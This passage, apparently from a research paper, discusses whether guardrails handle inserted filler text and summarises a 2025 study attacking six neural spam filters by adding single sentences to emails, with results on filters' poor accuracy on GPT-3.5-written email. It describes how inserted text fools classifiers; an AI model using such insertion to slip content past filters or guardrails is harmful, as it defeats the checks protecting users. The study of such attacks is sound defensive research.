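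There is little direct evidence on whether current guardrails trained on mixtures would handle fillers and positions they had not seen. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) ran a related test in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, adding single sentences to emails and testing six neural spam filters. They conclude that a legitimate sentence added to a spam email did little harm, while a spam sentence added to a legitimate email caused many more errors. However, one filter in their results table does badly with added legitimate sentences, and another has identical results for two different attacks, so the exact figures are unreliable. If the conclusion is right, a monotone filter would not help with the larger problem of spam sentences in legitimate emails, because added text can still raise its score.

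Hotoğlu and colleagues suggest using such attacks in training but don't report trying it. They also found that filters trained on one collection can do poorly on other email, even when no text is mixed in. Their six filters were 97% to 99% accurate on email from the collection they were trained on. On a balanced set of 1,000 emails written by GPT-3.5, the five trained from scratch were only 32% to 46% accurate, worse than guessing. The sixth, DistilBERT, which had been pretrained on a large body of general text, was 71% accurate.
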